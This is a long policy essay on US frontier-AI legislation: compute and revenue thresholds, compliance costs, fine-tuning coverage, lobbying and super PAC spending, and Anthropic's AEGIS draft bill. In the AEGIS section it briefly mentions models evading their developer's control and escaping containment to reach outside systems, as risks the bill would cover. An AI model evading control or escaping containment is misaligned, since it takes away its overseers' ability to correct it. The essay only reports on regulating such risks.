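Amodei has proposed something close to the second kind. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, lists the principles for legislation that he published on 30 November. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve its successors. A company well behind the frontier would not have to wait. The rule could also help Anthropic if a rival has the most capable model when it takes effect, and critics who think Anthropic is falling behind have concluded that it would.

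Large developers also have advantages that don't come from the law. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly on its own. Training requires heavy upfront spending, but each further use of the model costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as sales grow. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff also make it harder for new developers to enter. The paper found that the market for less capable models is competitive and includes many open-source models.

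A legal threshold set at the frontier does little to reduce competition because there is little there to begin with, while one set well below it puts compliance costs on firms that are competing. If training a frontier model costs $1 billion, a $5 million compliance bill adds half a per cent, which is unlikely to deter anyone who could otherwise afford to enter. Behind the frontier, where training costs much less, the same bill could decide whether a firm enters. Vipra and Korinek argued that weak competition gives regulators more reason to set safety and quality standards for the leading models, while watching for leaders that lobby to keep others out.

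### What compliance costs

The $5 million above is an assumption, and published estimates for paperwork alone are lower. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated in 2025 that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours of staff time in the first year. At $100 an hour, that is $110,000 to $280,000, or about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of a $20 million company's revenue. He got his figures by asking several AI models, whose answers varied widely, so the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

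An older European estimate is similar in size. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The estimate covers the EU's rules for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants, not its rules for frontier models.

Neither estimate includes the most expensive duties in recent American proposals, such as hosting outside evaluators year-round. They also leave out the cost of safeguards, which only careful companies would pay for without a legal requirement. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported Sacks's warning but gave no figure. Filing reports would be a minor burden for a start-up with $20 million in revenue, judging by the published numbers, but licensed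 auditors and long delays could ruin it.

### Whom the laws and bills cover

Legislators have used compute thresholds to determine which models a law covers and financial thresholds to determine which companies it covers. Some texts impose duties only when both thresholds are met, while others place light duties on anyone who trains a large enough model and heavier ones on rich companies.

| Law or bill | Compute line (operations) | Money condition | Firm that fine-tunes a covered model |
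|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Covered if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | None for basic duties; yearly revenue above $500 million for the full set | Covered if its own computing passes the line |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | As in SB 53 | Definitions close to SB 53's |
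| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None | Under Commission guidance, covered if it uses more than a third of the original computing |
| House FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 | None for basic duties; two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Original and later computing count together; the fine-tuner's position is unclear |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026, the basis of its AEGIS draft | Above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Money condition would exempt small firms |

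The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, has the most elaborate tiers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its basic duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its income. These developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and notify the government of serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, submit to a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI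 spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, roughly five companies are in the top tier.

The second tier shows why revenue alone is a poor measure of an AI company's size. Revenue of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, and a $5 million bill would take 30 per cent of that. But a company in that tier, though it has few customers, has spent at least $333 million a year on AI, so the same bill is at most 1.5 per cent of its annual AI budget.

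Some safety advocates also distrust exemptions. An earlier House draft, published in June, exempted developers with less than $50 million in yearly revenue and reserved its heavier duties for those above $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales could then train frontier models and have no duties under the bill. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by removing the revenue floor from its lowest tier, but a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still avoid the audit, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Thresholds based on money protect small competitors without regard to how dangerous their models are, and changing the amounts would not fix that.

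The final version of SB 53 was more favorable to smaller rivals than earlier drafts. To meet opponents' objections, the bill's supporters raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Under the earlier formula, the higher threshold cut the maximum burden of a $5 million compliance cost from 5 per cent of revenue to 1 per cent. This would be an odd change for supporters to accept if they wanted to protect large developers from competition.

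Penalties can offset some of the protection that thresholds give small developers. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to meet its reporting duties, which also apply to small developers. One day at the maximum is 5 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that makes $20 million a year, and 0.002 per cent for one that makes $50 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic's framework would instead tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue and increase them for repeated violations. Those penalties would be easier on small firms than the Act's.

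### When a small firm adapts a large model

Most AI start-ups never train a large model. They pay to use someone else's, or they fine-tune one that its developer has released, training it a little further on examples from their own field. If fine-tuning made them responsible for the whole model, a compute threshold would cover far more companies than those that train large models themselves.

Fine-tuning usually needs very little computing. A common rule of thumb is six operations per model parameter per token of text (a token is a word or part of one). Adapting a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^25. SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25, so the bill would have excluded nearly every start-up of this kind. The Commission's threshold, one third of the computing used to train the original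 model, has much the same effect.

On its natural reading, SB 53 also leaves out a firm that adds a little training to someone else's model, though less directly. Its definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, which could seem to cover such a firm. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, in the text published by Counsel Stack. A firm that adds 10^21 operations to an existing model has not used that much.

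The FRONTIER Act copies the first definition but words the second more loosely. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. A cautious lawyer might worry that a start-up which fine-tunes such a model has trained it, and that the original developer's computing counts towards the total. Even then, the start-up would not meet the spending condition for an audit, so it would owe only the basic reports. But it would have to write a safety report with little knowledge of how the original developer trained the model, and it would be subject to the fines.

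### The dispute over 10^25

In August 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record on small firms, writing that the company tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors", as Kahn reported. He also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, a view close to Vipra and Korinek's finding. He gave this as a reason to design rules carefully, and denied that it meant only one or a few companies would survive.

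His critics could soon compare that claim with a draft bill. On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing the bill to members of Congress. The draft, known as AEGIS and dated 29 September, would require testing, safety plans and outside evaluation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that it represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

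Sacks replied the next day. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced the opening of his post, where he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei wrote that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". He asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were pushing for, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Hot Air reprinted most of his argument, which was that the draft's threshold for a frontier model, 10^25 training operations, is 100 times too low because the actual frontier is at about 10^27. The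 threshold is also ten times lower than California's or New York's. Sacks called it a stale definition that the EU had invented three years earlier.

Sacks's arithmetic is right, and it is fair to ask why Anthropic chose the lower number when two states had already settled on the higher one. But he cites the definition of a frontier model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their financial conditions in the definitions of a large developer, so a compute threshold alone does not determine which companies have which obligations.

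Anthropic's June framework would cover a company only if it trains a model above 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. If the bill has the same conditions, a start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt whatever it trains, provided it spends less than $1 billion on research, and Sacks's charge that the line would catch "as many smaller models and companies as possible" is false.

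There is good but indirect evidence that the bill keeps the framework's money condition. In a statement reproduced by the newsletter thezvi, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act and a critic of the draft, said it closely matches the framework, though he and others also found places where it is weaker. The law firm Baker Botts attributes the condition to the framework in its summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), but does not say whether the bill repeats it. The bill probably includes the condition, but this is unconfirmed until someone quotes the clause that defines a covered developer.

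A narrower version of Sacks's complaint holds up even with the spending floor. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 doesn't affect poor companies, which the floor exempts, or companies already training at 10^27. It does affect rich companies whose best models fall between the two thresholds. These might include an established software firm that trains mid-sized models for its own products, or a well-funded newcomer. Such companies are the likeliest future competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they have no obligations under the state laws until they reach 10^26. Amodei could correctly reply that a company spending $1 billion on AI research can afford an audit, but it is still hard to describe a rule that covers these companies as applying only to the frontier.

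Without the floor, Sacks would be mostly right about developers, because many start-ups can train at 10^25. His claim about "most of Silicon Valley" would still need another step, since most of Silicon Valley does not train models from scratch. He therefore adds that a start-up or other business that fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) at 10^25 "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". The word "presumably" suggests that the draft does not spell this out. OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*, a South Korean opinion piece, quotes the passage in English.

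### How a fixed threshold ages

Sacks's October post made a different argument with the word "eventually". A threshold that covers only the largest developers today will cover smaller companies later, because computing gets cheaper while the threshold stays the same.

The cost of a training run is the number of operations, divided by the number a chip performs in an hour, times the hourly price of the chip. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second would need about 2.8 million hours for 10^25 operations at full speed. Chips in a real training run might manage 40 per cent of their rating, which raises the total to about 7 million hours. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the run costs about $17 million. The 40 per cent and the $2.50 are round assumptions, and the total leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, which can easily cost more than the final run.

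Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has estimated that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips improves by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate a dollar would buy 2.2 times as much after three years, and a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $8 million instead of $17 million. A compliance bill of $5 million would rise from 29 per cent of the cost of the run to 63 per cent. The cost of a run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $170 million to $80 million. Strong demand for chips could slow the fall in prices, but unless it stopped the fall altogether, a fixed compute threshold would still apply to cheaper runs over time.

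So Sacks is right that a 10^25 compute threshold on its own would be a bad permanent definition of the frontier. It is already a poor one, since a company with a good seed round could cross it. The thresholds in the other American texts would become outdated in the same way some years later. A revenue condition slows this a great deal, because cheaper chips do not give a start-up $500 million in AI revenue. But inflation and a growing market still push more companies over a fixed dollar amount.

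SB 1047 addressed this problem in an unusual way, whether or not its sponsor intended it to. The bill covered a model only if its training run cost more than $100 million and exceeded 10^26 operations, so models of that size would have dropped out of its scope as prices fell. On the estimates above, that would have taken about two years.

Other texts allow officials to adjust the threshold. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its thresholds at least every two years, taking account of efficiency, training costs, inflation and the effect on the companies covered. The department may raise the thresholds but not lower them. By contrast, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found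 the power to make rules in Anthropic's draft "almost nonexistent". If he is right, only Congress could correct an outdated threshold in the draft, which is the best argument against setting a low one. SB 53 has a milder form of the same weakness, because a power for California's attorney general to adjust a definition of a covered developer was struck out.

Raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper seems sensible if the purpose is to regulate the leading developers, but it is less clearly right if the purpose is to prevent disasters. Algorithms improve too, so a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2029 will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^25 in 2026. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon today will not become harmless because a rival trains one a hundred times larger. People who worry about absolute danger want the threshold to stay put or even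 fall, while people who worry about competition want it to follow the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's one-way power gives the second group what it wants where the two aims conflict.

Some researchers want to replace the single threshold. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the banking rules that governments adopted after the 2008 crisis, which place heavier requirements on banks whose failure would endanger others. It proposes scoring the models that companies use internally by *C* × *A* × *R*, where *C* is training compute, *A* is how independently the model can act, and *R* is how much of the economy depends on it. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day.

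Suppose a frontier model is trained with 10^27 operations and scores 1 on both *A* and *R*, while a start-up's model is trained with 10^25 and scores 0.2 and 0.01. The frontier model used 100 times as much compute, but its overall score is 50,000 times as high, so the start-up's obligations would be much lighter. Mehta says he wants to keep small and open-source projects free of heavy compliance. He also prefers gradually rising requirements to a sharp cutoff, because companies can arrange to stay just below a cutoff. The drawback is that somebody has to judge *A* and *R*, and a company can dispute those judgements in a way that it cannot dispute a count of operations. A compute threshold is crude, but companies can check it for themselves, which is useful, especially for small firms without lawyers.

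### Open-weight models

Legal thresholds could harm competition most when applied to open-weight models. Such models let a small company start with a good system without paying to train it, and they limit what large laboratories can charge. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, July 2026) reported that the two companies, which compete fiercely for customers, were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. It noted that both sell closed models and would benefit if governments looked harder at open ones. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He adds that open models only partly prevent the concentration of power because people still need computing resources to run them.

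The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork required for other general-purpose models, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The FRONTIER Act requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk after a "substantial modification", and it counts releasing a model's weights as an example. A developer that first sold access to its model and later gave the weights away would then have to publish another report. The burden is modest, and there is a reason for it, since a developer cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies.

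The greater risk is to the firms that use these models. Chinese laboratories released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, according to Hot Air, and American companies have come to depend on them because they cost up to 30 times less. Suppose an American start-up fine-tunes one of these models and the law is vague about who is responsible for the result. A regulator that cannot reach the original developer in Beijing can easily reach the start-up. The start-up's lawyers may therefore advise it to rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic instead, even if no regulator ever intends to bring a case. The vague wording would then give the large laboratories a customer, even if no threshold was set too low. Legislators can avoid this simply by specifying, as SB 1047 did, how much computing a company must add before it becomes responsible for a model.

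## What AI developers have lobbied for and against

AI companies have had several chances since 2024 to ask for strict rules that would protect them from competitors, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz mostly worked to weaken AI safety laws or stop states from passing them. Anthropic supported some laws and softened others. In October 2026 its own draft bill leaked, and many safety advocates turned against it.

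### Five disputes over AI laws

Sam Altman made the request that best fits Andreessen's theory in May 2023, when he proposed that a new federal agency license the most capable models. Licensing controls who can enter a market, and Stigler expected established industries to seek that control from government. OpenAI did not keep asking for it. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasted Altman's earlier support in Washington for broad regulation with the company's later efforts to avoid it.

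OpenAI had already changed sides by August 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep a means of shutting a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them for serious harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta objected that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what other people do with them. Google also opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it among start-up founders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

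Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. The forum thread *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* quotes the company's proposal to drop most enforcement before any harm occurred and "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". That would have reduced the burden on every covered developer, including Anthropic. After legislators accepted some of its changes, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not formally endorse it.

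California's next attempt, SB 53 of 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a law adds very little to Anthropic's costs but raises them for any rival with weaker practices, so the endorsement is consistent with the theory of raising rivals' costs. But Anthropic also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar policies, so it can't have expected much advantage over its closest competitors.

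Amodei has since claimed, in a reply to a critic, that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply in full. Amodei was describing private negotiations in which he had a stake, but the legislature's analysis gives his account some support, since it attributes the loss of the bill's audit requirement to opponents' objections.

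OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor campaigned openly against it. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested to Newsom in August 2025 that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the signed law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs complained that it regulated how companies build models, which he thought would entrench the biggest developers.

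In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic annoyed the White House by lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then argued in the New York Times for federal transparency rules instead of a freeze on state laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing senators to keep the freeze. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

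Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Jack Clark called its key definitions too broad and worried that large fines would hurt smaller companies. At the time, the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training, so his worry about small companies was misplaced. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the text close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

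| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Ten-year freeze on state laws (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Complained of a state patchwork | Welcomed the amended law | For |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then mildly favourable | Endorsed | Opposed | Criticised the bill, welcomed the amended law | Only with a strong federal standard |
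| Google | Opposed | No prominent position of its own | For, through lobbyists | No prominent position of its own | For |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the signed law a positive step | For, through lobbyists | Opposed, through the AI Alliance, an industry group | For |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical | For | Opposed | For, with states policing harmful uses |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz say they support preemption because a patchwork of state laws is hard to comply with. States pass many AI laws, on subjects from chatbots to hiring, but their laws on frontier models differ less because New York copied much of its law from California's. A company that objects to both laws probably objects to what they require as well as to having two of them.

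### What the companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent, $16.62 million and OpenAI $2.99 million, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives a lower total for Alphabet, $13.10 million, and lists Andreessen Horowitz among the ten technology companies that spent the most. Anthropic spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026).

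Anthropic's spending kept growing in 2026. The first-quarter figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). For the third quarter, Meta's total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other two come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

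| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2025, full year | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Anthropic spent about $5.7 million on lobbying in nine months, 50% more than OpenAI but less than a third of Meta's $19 million. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and its quarterly spending barely changed after that. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), links the rise in AI companies' spending to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of regulation.

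These totals don't show which side a company took, because American lobbying reports list bills and subjects but not positions. Anthropic's third-quarter report listed the AI provisions of a child-safety bill, export controls on chips, and a proposal to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. A company might lobby for the first two and against the third. Mother Jones (2026) reported that Anthropic had also spent at least $90,000 over a year promoting data-centre construction in California, which is unrelated to safety.

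OpenAI's list is more relevant to the theory of capture because it included antitrust protection for competitors that share information, alongside safety oversight and cybersecurity tests. Developers have a good reason to want this protection, since a company that discovers a dangerous flaw should be able to warn its rivals without fear of a lawsuit. But rivals who meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices and release dates, which is partly why antitrust law exists, so the wording of any exemption would matter a great deal. Much of the other lobbying seeks government help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told the Financial Times that the effort was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning an industrial policy that favours AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

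### The super PACs and the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, the main one opposed to strict AI rules, began in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened many politicians in 2024. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future has an affiliate called Think Big that supports Democrats, another called American Mission that supports Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

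Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year. Other donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, but its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

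The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News reviewed the records for *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Some of its other donors are anonymous. Neither network said much about AI in its ads. One ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah congresswoman whom Public First supported, simply quoted Trump saying that she would never let voters down.

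The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, which NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls perhaps the anti-regulation network's most prominent achievement. Money alone can't explain his defeat, since his supporters spent more than his opponents.

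Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million. Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Meta had put $65 million into four super PACs of its own and took back $25 million over the summer, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). The Intercept calculated that the two big networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

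By the end of the campaign, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won, including Wiener. Leading the Future's higher success rate proves little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Nor is it guaranteed the winners' support. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the winner of the Florida governor's race, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost.

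Anthropic's donations fit poorly with Sacks's theory. Wiener wrote SB 1047, which had heavier duties than SB 53 and which Anthropic would not fully endorse. A company that wanted only a mild rule to keep out competitors would be taking a risk by helping to elect him. A cynic could answer that Anthropic expected stricter rules anyway, and that $40 million was a reasonable price for friends among the people who would write them.

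### The accelerationists' own interests

Andreessen defines a bootlegger as someone who would make more money if a rule passed. A federal law preempting state AI laws would be such a rule for his own firm, Andreessen Horowitz. It would save money for every portfolio company those state laws cover, and the firm's partners would share the gain.

The venture firm behind $100 million of Leading the Future's money often says that it speaks for start-ups, or "little tech", but the Los Angeles Times described it as a large shareholder in OpenAI. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act reserve their full duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, a group that includes OpenAI but few start-ups. If the firm only wanted to protect small companies, it could accept such laws and focus on the thresholds. Its founders have another reason to oppose the laws, because they are investors in a company that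 must comply.

Sacks has similar interests. Issue One reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept stakes in more than 400 technology companies with ties to AI after he sold some of his better-known holdings. The executive order against state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025 gave Sacks a role in organising legal challenges to them. Investors in those companies stood to gain if the challenges succeeded.

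Andreessen and Sacks may believe what they say about growth and China, but Sacks treats a company's commercial interest in AI rules as evidence that it is lobbying in bad faith. By that standard, he and Andreessen are more open to that charge than Amodei, since they have invested in companies across the industry and have worked to remove rules that would cost those companies money.

### The AEGIS draft

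The draft bill that Politico revealed in October 2026 would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Independent evaluators registered with the department would regularly inspect each developer. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings.

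Under the draft bill Anthropic has pitched, an evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who could order a suspension only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Every other federal agency would lose the power to halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

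Under the AEGIS draft, a model that seemed likely to kill ten people would stay on the market, as Mother Jones pointed out, and so would one that made large-scale fraud easy. Anthropic took the figures from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and report on. The AEGIS draft uses them to decide when a court may act. A high threshold does less harm in a reporting rule, because a company that assesses its worst risks will also learn about smaller ones. In a blocking rule, it leaves the government unable to act on anything below the threshold.

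The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These requirements make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found another clause that seemed intended to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend an AI model. He thought the bill would leave Americans less protected from catastrophe than existing law does.

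Calvin also objected to the federal power that would replace those state powers under the draft. The Commerce Department would need to show that nothing short of suspension would prevent the disaster, and the judge would give no special weight to its expertise. The draft requires the judge to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but lists no considerations in favor of suspension. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the bill would make it harder than it already is for a court to restrict an AI that threatened all of humanity.

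Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions in thezvi, also objected to the timing. Republicans still controlled Congress, but he expected them to lose at least the House in November, as they did. He thought Anthropic was giving up strong state laws for a weak federal one just before safety advocates gained the votes to demand better. He concluded that the company was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against anyone.

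Anthropic had reasons for that fear. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June Washington used export controls to make it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and its drafting okay, but suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Requiring a judge to approve any shutdown would have protected Anthropic in June. It would also protect a company whose model was dangerous, and the judge would have to tell the two cases apart quickly. Even Bullock thought it "kind of wild" that evaluators would not need a government licence, because they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome inspection.

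Anthony Cimino replied for Anthropic within days. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and he promised to rewrite the preemption clause to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended the requirement for a judge, saying the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used". He also accepted that it was time to reconsider the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

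According to Cimino, Anthropic added two provisions to the draft after the summer's incidents. One would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its public release, and the other would require developers to report any model that escaped containment and reached outside systems. Mowshowitz welcomed the court provision in thezvi, but complained that an attack like the one on Hugging Face "would not trigger anything" under such high thresholds. He is right about the power to block, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, but a developer would have to report such an attack if Cimino described the draft accurately.

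Cimino's best argument was that some members of Congress won't support any AI safety bill that leaves state laws in place. LawAI (2026) gives the example of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who spent months looking for a Democrat willing to join him on a bill that would preempt state laws. Lori Trahan agreed only after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. Any federal law may therefore have to include preemption, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic had to offer it in an opening draft. Amodei, answering Calvin later in October, agreed that the company could have handled the bill better.

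### Research on how companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on American AI policy what regulatory capture would look like in this field, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about companies preventing regulation, weakening it, or steering it towards some goals at the expense of others, whereas accelerationists worry about rules that are too strict.

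Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which subjects officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the funding of academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to prestigious firms, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The counts reflect only what the experts chose to mention, so they can't show which channel matters most, and a different group might have worried more about barriers to entry. The study is still useful because lobbying totals cover only one of the six channels.

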